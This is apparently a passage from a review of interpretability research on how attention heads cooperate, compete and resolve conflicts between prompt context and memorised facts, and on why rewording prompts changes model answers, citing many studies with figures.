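*Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?* (Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues, 2025) studies a transformer small enough to analyse completely. It has one layer of 16 heads and no MLPs, so no later layer can adjust to the heads' output. The model reads a string of 0s, 1s and 2s followed by an equals sign. It must then output "4" if there are more 1s than 0s and "5" otherwise, followed by an end-of-sequence token.

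About half the heads had learned to solve the counting task without the others. A simple classifier trained on the output of one of these heads chose the right answer more than 98% of the time. About 40% of the heads did little better than guessing. The successful heads differed in that they gave 0s and 1s roughly equal attention and mostly ignored 2s. When the researchers imposed a similar pattern on all 16 heads, every head performed almost perfectly.

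However, the model's own output layer couldn't use most of the successful heads on their own. When Zsámboki and colleagues switched off all but one head, the model nearly always did no better than guessing, and it needed all 16 for perfect accuracy. Most heads had a strong bias towards "4" or "5" that the other heads had to balance. Two invented heads show how this works:

| Effect on the score of "4" minus that of "5" | More 1s | More 0s |
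|---|---|---|
| Head A | +5 | +3 |
| Head B | −3 | −5 |
| Total | +2 | −2 |

Head A alone would always produce "4" and head B alone would always produce "5", so each would be right only half the time. Both carry the same information about the count, and their opposite biases cancel out, so together they are always right even though they seem to conflict on every input.

Zsámboki and colleagues conclude that the heads act like an ensemble, a group of models that all attempt the same task and pool their answers. The heads cooperate more actively on the format, because the biases help the model write the end token at the right time. This is good evidence that opposing contributions can be part of a correct solution, but we can infer little from a single layer trained on one artificial task about how often this happens in a language model.

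Whether heads compete or cooperate can also change during training. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes small models in which all heads first learn to attend to the most important positions. One head then starts learning a different pattern while the others compensate, and eventually the heads specialise.

Heads that seem interchangeable may not be. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports heads that had the same attention patterns on average but quite different ones on individual sequences. Its preliminary experiments suggest that the heads' effects don't simply add up.

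Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 work together to count the characters in a line of text. The output of each important head in the first layer lies roughly along a straight line, but the sum of these outputs forms a curve that represents the count much more precisely. Five of these heads together account for 93% of the variation in the character count, and 11 heads across the first two layers account for 97%. Because no single head represents the full count, slight changes in several heads could cause an error even if no head's output points to a wrong count.

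## When the text in the prompt contradicts what the model has memorised

Most language models have memorised that Apple developed the iPhone. If a user writes that Google developed it and then asks who did, the model has two candidate answers, one from its training and one from the prompt. The model should not always prefer the same source, because the prompt may contain newer information than the training data, or it may repeat a falsehood.

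Models often follow the prompt when it contradicts what they have memorised. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five models followed a single contradicting passage at least 94% of the time. But the outcome can depend on small details such as the question's wording, so these conflicts are a plausible source of inconsistent answers.

### Following both answers through the model

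Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of them. They projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary after every layer and compared the logits of "Apple" and "Google" to see where each answer came from.

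In the early layers, the logit for "Apple" is highest at the word "iPhone", where the first MLP roughly doubles it (on average from 0.90 to 1.93 in the second sentence). The logit for "Google" is highest at the word "Google". Attention heads then bring both answers to the last position, where both logits rise to about 15. "Google" only begins to pull ahead there after the fifth of the 12 layers.

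The name mover heads that copy "Mary" in the sentence about John and Mary (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) also promote "Google" here. L10H7 and L11H10, the heads that suppress copying, oppose them and account for about 70% of the heads' total contribution in favour of "Apple" over "Google". They do this by attending to "Google" and lowering its score, not by promoting "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues ablated both, the share of right answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

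Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied the order of these steps in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:" and blocked the last position's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. The last position receives information about the question first. Later heads retrieve an answer, either "Rome" from the false statement or "Paris" from the word "France", where earlier layers have added facts about the country.

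If the prompt also contained a true statement, GPT-2 XL chose "Paris" 97.6% of the time, copying it from that statement instead of retrieving it from "France".

The late timing seems to be general. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral families. In every family, the scores of the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers.

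### Changing the answer by rescaling a few heads

If a few heads determine the answer, changing them should change it. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested this on single heads in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others, as in "The capital of Poland is London", and looked for heads whose output favoured either the memorised answer ("Warsaw") or the one in the prompt ("London"). In Pythia-1.4b, they chose L15H7 as the memory head, the kind that favours the memorised answer, and multiplied its value vectors by various numbers.

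In two heads of GPT-2 small and three of Pythia-6.9b, Ortu and colleagues instead multiplied the attention weight from the last position to the false answer by five. Jin and colleagues used path patching to find heads that made the intended answer less likely, then removed those heads. The table shows how often each model gave the intended answer.

| Model | Intervention | Intended answer | Before | After |
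|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4b | One head multiplied by −0.7 | Prompt | 26% | 86% |
| Pythia-1.4b | The same head strengthened | Memory | 43% | 50% |
| GPT-2 small | Attention in two heads multiplied by 5 | Memory | 4% | 50% |
| Pythia-6.9b | Attention in three heads multiplied by 5 | Memory | 30% | 50% |
| Eight models, average | Usually about 5% of heads removed | Memory | 50% | 94% |
| Eight models, average | Usually about 5% of heads removed | Prompt | 50% | 89% |

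These effects are large, but they overstate what the heads do in normal use. Multiplying a memory head's output by −0.7 makes it suppress the answers it usually promotes, which is more drastic than switching it off. Multiplying an attention weight of 0.4 by five gives 2.0, but softmax weights can't exceed 1. And 5% of the heads in GPT-2 XL is 60 heads, which is more than a few.

It was also easier to make Pythia-1.4b copy the prompt than to make it recall a fact. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because MLPs store much of a model's factual knowledge, so changing heads alone may not be enough. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in its subtitle, "Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall".

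The heads are also less general than the label "memory head" suggests. L15H7 mostly promotes geographical words. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on a dataset with many kinds of facts, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more answers that were neither. Jin and colleagues call their heads universal because those found with capitals also worked on other relations. But in GPT-2 XL, removing them raised memorised answers from 59% to 98% for capitals and only from 42% to 53% for continents.

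Combining too many interventions can undo some of their benefit. Li and colleagues found that some heads switch which answer they promote when a persuasive paragraph supports the false one, and they also tested removing several heads at once in that setting. The best single removal raised the probability of the right answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three heads raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

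Their own method avoids some of this by choosing about five heads that help with every kind of prompt. It runs the model once to record these heads' outputs, then again with scaled copies of those outputs added. This almost completely reversed the model's preference for the false answer, even with persuasive paragraphs. A few heads can therefore be enough to steer a model, even if many others normally contribute to its choice.

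### What two reproduction studies confirmed

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) and a study by Campregher and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments of Ortu and colleagues. Both confirmed that a few heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9b strongly affect whether the model gives the memorised answer or the one in the prompt. However, Dotsinski and colleagues could not confirm that Pythia stores the memorised answer at the subject.

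They also found that, without the false statement, GPT-2 small gave the right answer to only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although the original study was supposed to include only facts the model knew. The other prompts probably involved no conflict, but the main results held when they were removed. In a more extreme case, Fouilhé and colleagues found that GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in their test, so these models had no memorised answer that could compete with a false one.

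In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, one head, L27H20, clearly favoured the false answer, but support for the right one was spread over many heads. Switching off L27H20 had only a mild effect, as did strengthening the two heads that most favoured the right answer. At best, the share of right answers rose from 15% to 22%.

This could mean that Llama has fewer specialised heads, or that the search missed them. Dotsinski and colleagues searched by projecting each head's output onto the vocabulary, which can miss important heads. They also could not explain why about half of each answer's final logit appeared only in the last layer.

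### Wording, sentence structure and subject matter

Dotsinski and colleagues also changed the word at the start of the prompt and replaced the unfinished second sentence with a question such as "What company developed iPhone?" The table shows how often GPT-2 small chose the right answer over the false one, with and without strengthening L10H7 and L11H10.

| Form of the prompt | Normal heads | Strengthened heads |
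|---|---|---|
| "Review:" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Fact Check:" | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| "Redefine:" | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| "Validate:" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Redefine:" followed by a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Phrasing the prompt as a question helped about as much as strengthening the heads, probably because the model could no longer simply finish a sentence it had just seen. The comparison is inexact because the question prompts covered somewhat different facts. The 94.0% is also misleading because it leaves out the roughly 1,400 of 4,329 prompts to which the model gave neither answer. With those included, strengthening the heads raised the share of right answers from 50% to 64%.

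Campregher and colleagues got a similar result by varying the sentence structure. They used three patterns, including "iPhone was developed by Google" and "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google". GPT-2 gave the right answer in at most 4% of cases when the false statement and the unfinished sentence had the same structure, and in 3% to 22% when the structures differed.

Newer models are also sensitive to wording. Fouilhé and colleagues put the same false statement before differently worded prompts, such as "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In Qwen3-14B, the phrasing changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points.

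Irrelevant text can matter as much. Putting roughly 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8b followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. In some Ministral models, similar filler lowered that rate by up to 39 percentage points. These experiments measured only the models' answers, so it isn't clear which heads, if any, cause these changes.

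Even an explicit instruction can backfire. When Jin and colleagues told GPT-2 XL to answer from its internal memory and ignore the context, its share of memorised answers about capitals fell from 59% to 13%.

The subject of the question also affects which heads matter. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about cars or computers. Strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 made the right answer more likely than the false one in those two categories and in one about the internet, but not in the others. In Pythia-6.9b, Campregher and colleagues found that L24H5 favours the false answer when the answer is a place and the right one when it is a language. Its average effect across the dataset was close to zero, so a search that used only averages would have missed it.

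### Do these heads suppress falsehoods or copying?

Product names explain the results for cars and computers. Many of them, such as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007", include the company's name, so a model can get the company right by copying it. Campregher and colleagues found that 62% of the GPT-2 prompts contained the answer in this way.

They split the prompts by whether the name contained the right answer, and multiplied the attention weights in L10H7 and L11H10 by ten. GPT-2 then answered correctly in 71% of cases when the name contained the answer, but in only 23% when it did not. In 45% of the latter group, it gave neither the right answer nor the false one. Lowering the score of "Google" evidently doesn't supply the missing fact. Pythia-6.9b was better at recalling facts that weren't in the prompt, but a similar change raised its share of right answers only from about 30%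 to 40%.

A second test distinguishes the two explanations more directly. Campregher and colleagues replaced each false statement with a true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Heads that suppress copying should lower the score of "Apple", while heads that target falsehoods should not affect it.

Strengthening the heads made the models less accurate. GPT-2's accuracy fell below 90% with attention weights five times as large and below 70% with weights ten times as large. Pythia's also fell below 70% at ten times, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". This is good evidence that the heads suppress copying in general, as McDougall and colleagues concluded from ordinary web text. They help with false statements only because copying gives the wrong answer there, so strengthening them is not a reliable way to make a model more truthful.

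### How a single word can raise a wrong answer

A prompt can make a wrong answer more probable without stating anything false. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to complete "Greece is located on the continent of". When they put the word "Asia" before this sentence, "Asia" became more probable as the answer, although "Europe" remained the most probable. When they instead put "Iraq is located on the continent of Asia" before it, "Asia" became more probable than "Europe", even though the added statement is true and unrelated to Greece.

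Contextual entrainment is the tendency of a token to become more probable merely because it appeared earlier in the prompt. It has been found in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, even with random words. For example, when "Promotion" came before a question about the colour of mangoes, it became a more probable answer. Such words usually start with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and appearing in the prompt can multiply it by 10 to 100.

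Unlike an induction head's copying, the effect doesn't require an earlier phrase to recur, but it does depend on meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the word's logit rose by an average of 3.70 when it came from a true statement and 4.72 when it came from a false one. These increases multiply the word's probability by about 40 and 112, respectively, relative to a word whose logit stays the same.

Related text can also help. The model's most likely continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia's language came first, the most likely continuations were mostly related to Spanish.

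To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of Llama's 1,024 heads an on-off switch and trained all the switches together. The training rewarded a larger gap between the right answer and the distracting word, and penalised using more heads than necessary. Training the switches together accounts for how heads affect one another, which testing heads one at a time does not.

The method found 36 heads for questions about capitals. One prompt stated that Germany's capital is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. Switching off these heads moved "Berlin" from second place among the possible next tokens to 53rd, and "Moscow" from fourth to 68th. The table gives averages for capitals that Niu and colleagues had not used to find the heads.

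| | No distracting text | Distracting text | Distracting text, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distracting word | 8.75 | 12.99 | 8.01 |
| Difference | 10.76 | 7.69 | 13.20 |

Switching off the heads almost exactly cancelled the increase in the distracting word's logit. It did little general damage, lowering accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by at most about three percentage points.

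But for capitals, the distraction rarely mattered. A difference of 7.69 still makes the right answer about 2,000 times as probable as the distracting word, and the right answer ranked first on average with or without the distraction. Distraction is a greater risk for facts the model knows less well. For the colour of a fruit's flesh, the difference with distracting text was only 0.97, which makes the right answer about 2.6 times as probable. A model that samples its answers would often get such a question wrong. Removing the heads for that relation widened the difference to 11.16.

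Each of the 15 relations tested had its own set of between 30 and 110 heads, with some overlap between sets. The set for capitals had 36 heads, for example, and the set for the colour of fruit had 56. Niu and colleagues see this variation as evidence against the fixed memory and context heads that Jin and colleagues described. It also means that no single set of heads controls distraction for every relation.

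### Contradictions within the model's own memory

A model can also memorise two incompatible facts when its training texts disagree. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created such conflicts by training four models on biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half had two biographies that differed in one detail, such as their university. The researchers then prompted the models with text like "Niels Cavalli studies at University of".

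In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the conflict appeared late. Predictions became more certain through the middle layers whether or not the model had learned two versions. From about layer 40, a copy trained on only one version kept becoming more certain, while the model trained on both became less certain.

Pham and colleagues then gave both copies the same prompt and patched outputs from the copy without contradictions into the conflicted copy. The table shows how often this made the conflicted copy switch to the other version of the fact. The last column covers real people, places and events, about which the researchers had also added contradictory statements to the training text.

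| Model | Top 5 heads in one layer | All heads in one layer | Top 30 heads across layers | Top 30 heads, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.8% | 21.4% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9% | 61.9% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 49.4% | 66.5% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.8% | 58.6% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

Five heads always produced at least half the effect of their whole layer, but never changed the answer in more than half of cases. Thirty heads from different layers worked far better. They were less effective on real facts, perhaps because those names had appeared in many other training texts, and fewer heads favoured only one of the two versions.

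The researchers selected the 30 heads separately for each prompt. When they patched only the heads that recurred in at least half of the prompts (between 5 and 27, depending on the model), the answer changed in 5% to 52% of cases for fictional people and 3% to 29% for real facts. They conclude that a universal circuit for resolving such conflicts is unlikely, though their search was fairly crude. More probably, separate circuits retrieve the prompt's version and the memorised one, and the stronger signal determines the answer.

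Even the successful patching of 30 heads shows only which heads can deliver an answer, not which heads choose between two. The copy without contradictions has learned only one university for each person, so its heads' outputs may contain that answer. Patching the value fetchers in the experiments with boxes had the same limitation.

The case for a few decisive heads is therefore strongest for false statements tested on GPT-2 and Pythia with narrow, repetitive prompts. It is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B. For distraction and contradictory memories, dozens of heads are relevant, and they change with the question.

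Heads may also be the wrong unit to count. *To Copy or Not to Copy* describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned models to choose between the prompt and their prior knowledge, and found a single direction in one layer that shifts them between the two. Many heads could write along such a direction, so the choice could be easy to control even if no small group of heads determines it.

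## Why rewording a request changes the answer

Wording can change a model's answer even when the prompt contains nothing false or distracting. When researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for the opposites of the same words, it was up to four times as accurate with some prompts as with others. Some prompts gave an instruction, such as "The antonym of push is", and others gave examples, such as "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; push:". *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this variation to attention heads whose output names the task.

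### Heads that name the task

Yang and colleagues studied 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a product's maker. Their most detailed results come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

The researchers projected each head's output at the last token onto the vocabulary and looked at the ten tokens it promoted most. A head counted as a lexical task head for a prompt if at least one of those tokens was on a list of words that describe the task, such as "city" or "capital". It counted for a whole style of prompt (instructions or examples) if it passed this test in at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

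| Prompt | Head | Words it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | L16H25 | cities, towns |
| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | L16H25 | cities, towns |
| The company that produces Mini E is | L16H25 | companies, firms |
| The antonym of push is | L13H22 | opposite, reverse |
| dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse: | L13H22 | multiple, extended |

The prompt with London and Seoul is the most informative because it gives examples without using the word "city". When a prompt contains that word, a head might promote "cities" by copying it. Here, the model must have inferred the task from the pairs. L16H25 promotes "companies" when the answer should be a company, so its general function may be to name the kind of answer required.

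The test is lenient, since nine of the ten tokens can be irrelevant, and its results depend on the word lists. However, the test found similar heads with lists written by three other language models.

On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads appeared with both instructions and examples. This figure covers only prompts the model answered correctly.

To check that the heads do the same job whether a prompt gives instructions or examples, Yang and colleagues patched the heads' outputs into prompts that don't specify a task, such as "Japan:". They averaged each head's output over many prompts about capitals, scaled the average and substituted it for the head's output on the new prompt. Averaging removes most of the information about particular countries, so the patch should carry the task but not the answer. The model then named more capitals correctly, and averages from instructions and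 from examples worked about equally well. Averages from prompts about currencies did not have this effect, even though related tasks share some heads.

Patching recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns that a patch can shift probabilities without transferring a computation from one prompt to another. Yang and colleagues' result is better evidence than a shift in probabilities because their patch produced correct answers, and did so only when it came from the right task.

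The heads also affect more complicated tasks. On two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located, patching recovered 12% to 50% of performance. In programming problems, strengthening the heads that promote "Python" made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time. Strengthening them too much made it repeat the word "Python".

### From the task to the answer

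Lexical task heads name the task, and the heads that Yang and colleagues call retrieval heads promote the answer. A model associates Japan with many things, including Tokyo, the Japanese language and kimonos. The lexical task heads seem to steer the retrieval heads towards the kind of association the prompt calls for.

If the lexical task heads respond weakly, the model may fall back on a general association. For example, Dodge made the Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, but when asked who made it, the model sometimes answers with the name of the film.

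The evidence for this account varies in strength:

| Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Successful prompts activate more lexical task heads, and more strongly | Correlation |
| Adding examples increases the number and strength of these heads, and one or both correlate with accuracy in 14 of 17 tasks | Correlation |
| Amplified outputs from successful prompts repair some failed prompts | Causal |
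| The same change makes more retrieval heads promote the right answer | Causal |
| An ambiguous example weakens the heads for the intended task and strengthens those for another | Correlation, described as exploratory |

Strengthening these heads can repair failed prompts, but their weakness may not have caused the failures, since the patch might make up for some other fault. A more direct test would be to weaken the heads in a successful prompt to their level in a failed one and check whether the same wrong answer appears. Yang and colleagues accept that lexical task heads are only part of how a model represents a task.

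### Why earlier studies found different heads

Earlier research suggested that instructions and examples rely on mostly different heads. It studied function vectors, each of which represents a task as the sum of a few heads' average outputs. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average from intact prompts and score the head by how much more likely the right answer becomes. The highest-scoring heads are used to build the function vector. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages each head's score over 37 tasks.

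*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that a task vector serves the same purpose but comes from the whole residual stream. Such a vector can replace much of the information that examples provide. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), inserting one raised accuracy on knowledge tasks from 6.6% to 63.3% when the prompt had no examples, but only from 70.3% to 80.3% when it had two.

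*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) built function vectors from instructions and from examples, and found that the two kinds depend on largely different attention heads. The instruction heads were more useful with examples than the example heads were with instructions.

This is compatible with the 73% overlap because the methods select different heads. One selects function-vector heads, which help restore the answer, and the other selects lexical task heads, which produce readable words about the task. Yang and colleagues found little overlap between the 20 leading function-vector heads in Llama and the lexical task heads, so the model seems to represent a task in at least two ways. Switching from an instruction to examples could preserve one representation and change the other, which might be why accuracy varies even though many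 heads are the same.

### An example that fits two tasks

Yang and colleagues noticed that the model made some of its errors on prompts like "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task is to name a product's maker, but North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country of origin. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge", as if the task were to name a country.

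Apple isn't a country, so only one of the two tasks fits both examples and the answer is wrong. Contextual entrainment, which favours words already in the prompt, can't explain the mistake because "America" doesn't appear there.

To look for a competing task, Yang and colleagues compared prompts containing the missile example with prompts that replaced it with a clear one, such as "Gmail: Google". With the missile, fewer lexical task heads for makers were active and their outputs were weaker, while the heads for countries responded more strongly. The researchers did not intervene on either group in this comparison, so the heads' activity could result from an earlier error in identifying the task rather than cause the wrong answer.

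*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) suggests how a single example could have so much influence. It found that the examples' contributions to a function vector roughly add up, with weights that depend on attention. Suppose "Siri: Apple" contributes 1 to the maker task, while the missile contributes 0.2 to the maker task and 0.8 to the country task, because North Korea is more familiar as a country than as a manufacturer. These invented numbers give the following totals:

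| Weight on Siri | Weight on the missile | Maker task | Country task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The intended task is stronger when the examples have equal weight, but the other task is stronger if the missile example gets more attention, perhaps because it comes last. The paper also suggests that attention can reduce the weight of ambiguous examples, which would help prevent such errors. Lexical task heads may not combine examples in the same way as function vectors.

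Yang and colleagues found a similar effect when the model had to choose a number from a list. After "[2, 5] → 2" and "[3, 4] → 4", the rule must be to choose the even number, and the model did so 94% of the time. After "[2, 5] → 2" and "[4, 3] → 4", the rule could also be to choose the first number, and the model's accuracy at choosing the even number fell to 0%.

Both rules fit the second pair of examples, so the first number is a reasonable answer, although the researchers treat it as a failure. The evidence from heads is also weaker here, because the heads they associate with the even-number rule promote words like "pair" and "duo", which could just as well describe a list of two numbers.

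Other behavioural evidence supports the idea that tasks compete. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) tested Llama 2 models on tasks that combined two operations, such as giving opposites and swapping words. Examples of only one operation shifted the models' answers towards that simpler task.

### One wrong example among several

Examples can also contradict each other. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on two tasks. The models had to infer which arithmetic operation the examples used in one task, and learn invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat", in the other. Without examples the models could only guess, so memorised knowledge wasn't enough.

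One wrong example among as many as eight lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. When an answer in the arithmetic task changed from right to wrong, it followed the wrong example's rule 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama 3.2 3B. The drop in accuracy also depended on the wrong example's position, although every example was equally informative.

Simple classifiers could detect both rules in the early and middle layers, but the model's predictions only began to favour particular rules in the late layers. Jiao and colleagues therefore looked for one kind of head at each stage. Vulnerability heads, mostly in early and middle layers, attend strongly to certain positions and change their output a lot when the example there is wrong. A head's score for the example in position $p$ is

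$$\text{vulnerability}_p = A_p \times \frac{\lVert o_{\text{wrong}} - o_{\text{right}} \rVert}{\lVert o_{\text{right}} \rVert}$$

$A_p$ is the head's average attention to the tokens in that example, and $o$ is the head's output when the example is right or wrong. Susceptible heads are those whose support for the right rule over the wrong one falls most when an example is wrong. Most of them are in late layers.

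The researchers then removed 5, 8 or 10 heads of each kind while the models did the arithmetic task with a wrong example. The table gives the range of relative changes in performance, in per cent.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6 to 8.5 | 8.2 to 10.3 | −4.7 to −0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9 to 1.9 | 1.6 to 1.9 | −4.2 to −0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 to 11.1 | 0.9 to 4.3 | −4.4 to −0.7 |
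| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 to 4.6 | 1.3 to 2.0 | −4.9 to −0.9 |

Jiao and colleagues report an improvement of "over 10%", but only two of the 24 combinations reached that level, and the average was 3.9%. These are also relative gains, so an 11% improvement would raise 50% accuracy to only 55.5%. Still, removing random heads always made performance worse, which is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to the errors.

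Removing the vulnerability heads also moderately reduced the differences between positions. In Qwen3-4B, it made L30H29 and L31H5, two susceptible heads in late layers, less responsive to the wrong example. Some susceptible heads may therefore work normally but receive a mixed signal from earlier layers. Ten of that model's 20 most susceptible heads were the same in both tasks, compared with four of its 20 most vulnerable heads.

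A suggested answer can mislead a model in a similar way. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) replaced the outputs of three heads with their outputs from a prompt without the suggestion. This reversed 17 of the 76 answers that the suggestion had changed. These heads matter, but most of the changed answers did not depend on them alone.

### Explanations that do not rely on specialised heads

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain the effect of wording without identifying any heads. They treat the rest of the model after a given layer as a mathematical function of the residual stream vector $h$ at the last token. If two prompts with the same meaning produce vectors that differ by $\Delta h$, the log probability of an answer differs by at most roughly

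$$|\Delta \log p| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log p \rVert \times \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

The first factor, the size of the gradient, measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in $h$. Liu and Chu tested 12 question templates on models with up to 4 billion parameters. The gradient generally fell from layer to layer, but the distance between the vectors grew enough to raise the bound. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance rose from almost 0 to about 70. They conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas their image classifier mostly brought images of the same kind closer together.

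The bound shows only how different the answers could be. If $\Delta h$ points in a direction that doesn't affect the answer, even a large distance has little effect. The comparison with the image classifier also seems unfair. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to the same length before measuring distances, but their formula for language models doesn't do this. Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer as each layer adds to them, so the distance between them could grow even if the angle between them didn't.

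Liu and Chu also replaced one prompt's vector with the other's partway through the model. The table gives the average difference in the log probability of the right answer for Qwen1.5-4B on multiple-choice science questions, and the corresponding probability ratio.

| Point of replacement | Difference in log probability | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 12 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
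| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

Some of this reduction is inevitable, because replacing the vector after the last layer would make the answers identical. The remaining difference presumably arises because later heads still read from the other words in the original prompt. This explanation complements the one based on heads, since heads and MLPs create the distance that Liu and Chu measure. Researchers who study heads try to find out which of these components matter.

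*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) examines a more specific cause in MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images. For one chest X-ray, the model favoured "yes" by 8.75 logits when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" but favoured "no" by 0.625 when asked "Is pleural fluid present?" The activation of one sparse autoencoder feature in layer 17 rose from 0 on the first question to 268 on the second. Undoing this change made the model favour "yes" again, by 2.0 logits. This recovered 28% of the shift, compared with an average of 8% for ten other features.

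They tested this intervention on only one pair of questions and present it as a case study. They suggest that the feature distinguishes questions about whether something is present from questions about ruling it out. This distinction doesn't explain their example, because both questions ask whether fluid is present.

Sadanandan and Behzadan then fine-tuned the model to be more consistent. Rewarding only consistency made it answer "yes" to every question. When they also rewarded accuracy, the share of questions whose answer changed with the wording fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy stayed about the same. In a separate comparison, training layers 0 to 10 stabilised the scores more than training layers 15 to 19, even though the feature is in layer 17. The best layers for preventing an inconsistency may therefore come before the layer where researchers can see it. This evidence is also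 compatible with a role for attention heads, since several heads and MLPs could contribute to the same feature.

Some rewordings effectively change the request. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, argue that prompts frame a task. For example, telling a model to look for contradictions between two sentences can change how it judges them. Kim and colleagues measured only the models' behaviour, but such framing could plausibly work through lexical task heads.

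Framing is less likely to matter when only the format changes. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measured how 50 open models responded to details such as letter case and separators, and concluded that several factors influence their sensitivity. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also describes a mixture of causes as likely, including different attention patterns and superficial associations learned in training, but does not test this explanation.

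### Changes that come from scoring

Flawed scoring does compete with the head account as an explanation, because it would mean there is less inconsistency to explain. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from the scoring. A program that accepts only one exact answer marks a synonym as wrong, so if a new wording leads the model to use the synonym, its score falls even though its answer is still right.

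The scoring method can have a large effect on a model's results even without rewording. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma 4 scored 86.6% on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity when the researchers compared the probabilities of the options, but 45.7% when they marked its written answers. Qwen3.6 scored higher on written answers, with 85.9% compared with 59.2% using option probabilities.

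This problem may affect Liu and Chu's finding that the template usually explains more of the variation in logits than the question does. Several of their templates end after the options, without "Answer:", so the next token may not be a letter even if the model would go on to choose the right option. Scoring might also explain some of the fourfold difference in Llama's accuracy on opposites, since many words have more than one opposite.

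Recent models can answer consistently when rewording preserves the meaning of a request. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 285 prompts about protecting a living subject and kept the 262 that two AI judges accepted as equivalent. Four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they prioritised the living subject.

But scoring can't explain every change. Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 pairs of questions that meant nearly the same thing but got clearly opposite written answers from MedGemma about the same image. Such reversals may be uncommon, since the researchers report them in only 0.16% of the pairs in their benchmark. The 14.6% rate before fine-tuning came from a much smaller set of yes-or-no questions, for which they compared the scores of "yes" and "no".

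## What the findings support in writing prompts

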